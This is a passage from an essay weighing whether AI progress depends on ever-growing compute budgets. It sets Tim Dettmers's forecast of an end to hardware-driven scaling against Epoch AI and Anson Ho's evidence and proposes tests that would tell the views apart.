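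Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for making models run on less precise numbers, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that steady progress has always needed exponentially growing resources. For years, better graphics chips supplied much of that growth at little extra cost. He thinks their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features manufacturers can add only once, such as faster memory and a move from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. Moving data around a chip also accounts for a growing share of its cost, so adding more arithmetic units no longer helps much. He expects the remaining gains from better-designed racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027, and gives scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

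Dettmers is right that nobody can keep halving the precision of numbers. But Dan Fu of Together AI, which rents out computing power, replied in the company's *Research POV* (2025) that developers use existing chips so poorly that better software and hardware design could yield another tenfold gain. Fu's employer benefits if customers believe this. Epoch provides more useful evidence, reporting that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Memory and connections between chips are therefore still improving enough to matter, although Dettmers could reply that these are the gains he expects to run out.

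The first year of Dettmers's forecast is almost over, and spending on compute has not slowed. The second ends in December 2027, close to Ord's date and to when training runs would reach nine months. Dettmers still considers AI useful, and a month after predicting the end of scaling, he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of all code and text.

### A year of gains with little more training compute

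In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation than scale-dependent methods, since those would need growing compute to deliver larger gains. Progress may still depend on larger budgets, because OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data, including the simulated tasks that models practise on during reinforcement learning.

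More compute for post-training could also explain the gains without raising total compute much, because reinforcement learning started from such a low base. Ho says there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. This explanation is also hard to separate from better data, because a simulated task improves a model only when the company uses compute to train the model on it.

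Longer answers explain part of the improvement, but probably not most of it. They accounted for most of the gain in the early reasoning model that Ord analysed. However, later models matched earlier scores with far fewer tokens, so they must have improved in some other way.

Denain and Wu point out that figures for the final training run also exclude the compute that companies use for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The figures can omit distillation too, and Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

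The best explanation is probably better data and more reinforcement learning, with some help from longer answers, all of which cost money. Anthropic's yearly spending on compute has risen about ninetyfold since 2023, when it was $433 million. The year Ho describes is good evidence that progress doesn't require ever larger final training runs, but total budgets were growing very fast at the time, so we can't tell from it what would happen if they stopped growing.

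### What would tell the views apart

| | If budgets keep growing | If budgets level off |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration view | Capability grows faster each year, and methods improve at a rising rate when compared at equal compute | Growth slows a little, then recovers as better methods and AI researchers make up for the missing compute |
| Scaling-only view | Capability keeps growing at about the present rate or more slowly, while costs rise steeply | Growth soon falls to roughly what cheaper chips allow, unless someone finds a fundamental advance |

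Both views allow for rapid progress while budgets grow, so another year of higher scores would do little to settle the dispute. Comparing each year's methods with the previous year's at the same budget would help more, but companies rarely publish such comparisons. If the newer methods' lead grew every year, that would favour the acceleration view. A steady lead would show that methods were improving without accelerating, and a shrinking one would favour the scaling-only view.

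Developers with less money provide a rougher test. Dettmers points to the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which he says have reached frontier performance with far fewer resources. If new ideas matter most, such companies should sometimes take the lead. In mid-2026, Epoch AI found that the best models with publicly available parameters were four months behind the best closed ones, and that the gap had widened slightly since the previous October. This is only weak evidence for the scaling-only view, because small developers can copy methods and train on the leaders' outputs. If one of them moved clearly ahead on a small total budget, without distilling a larger model, that would be much stronger evidence that ideas are important.

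The clearest test would come if budgets levelled off. A few more months of gains would prove little, because companies would still have unfinished experiments and unused ideas from before. If efficiency kept improving at its old rate for two or three years on a fixed supply of chips, it would be hard to argue that better methods had depended on growing budgets.
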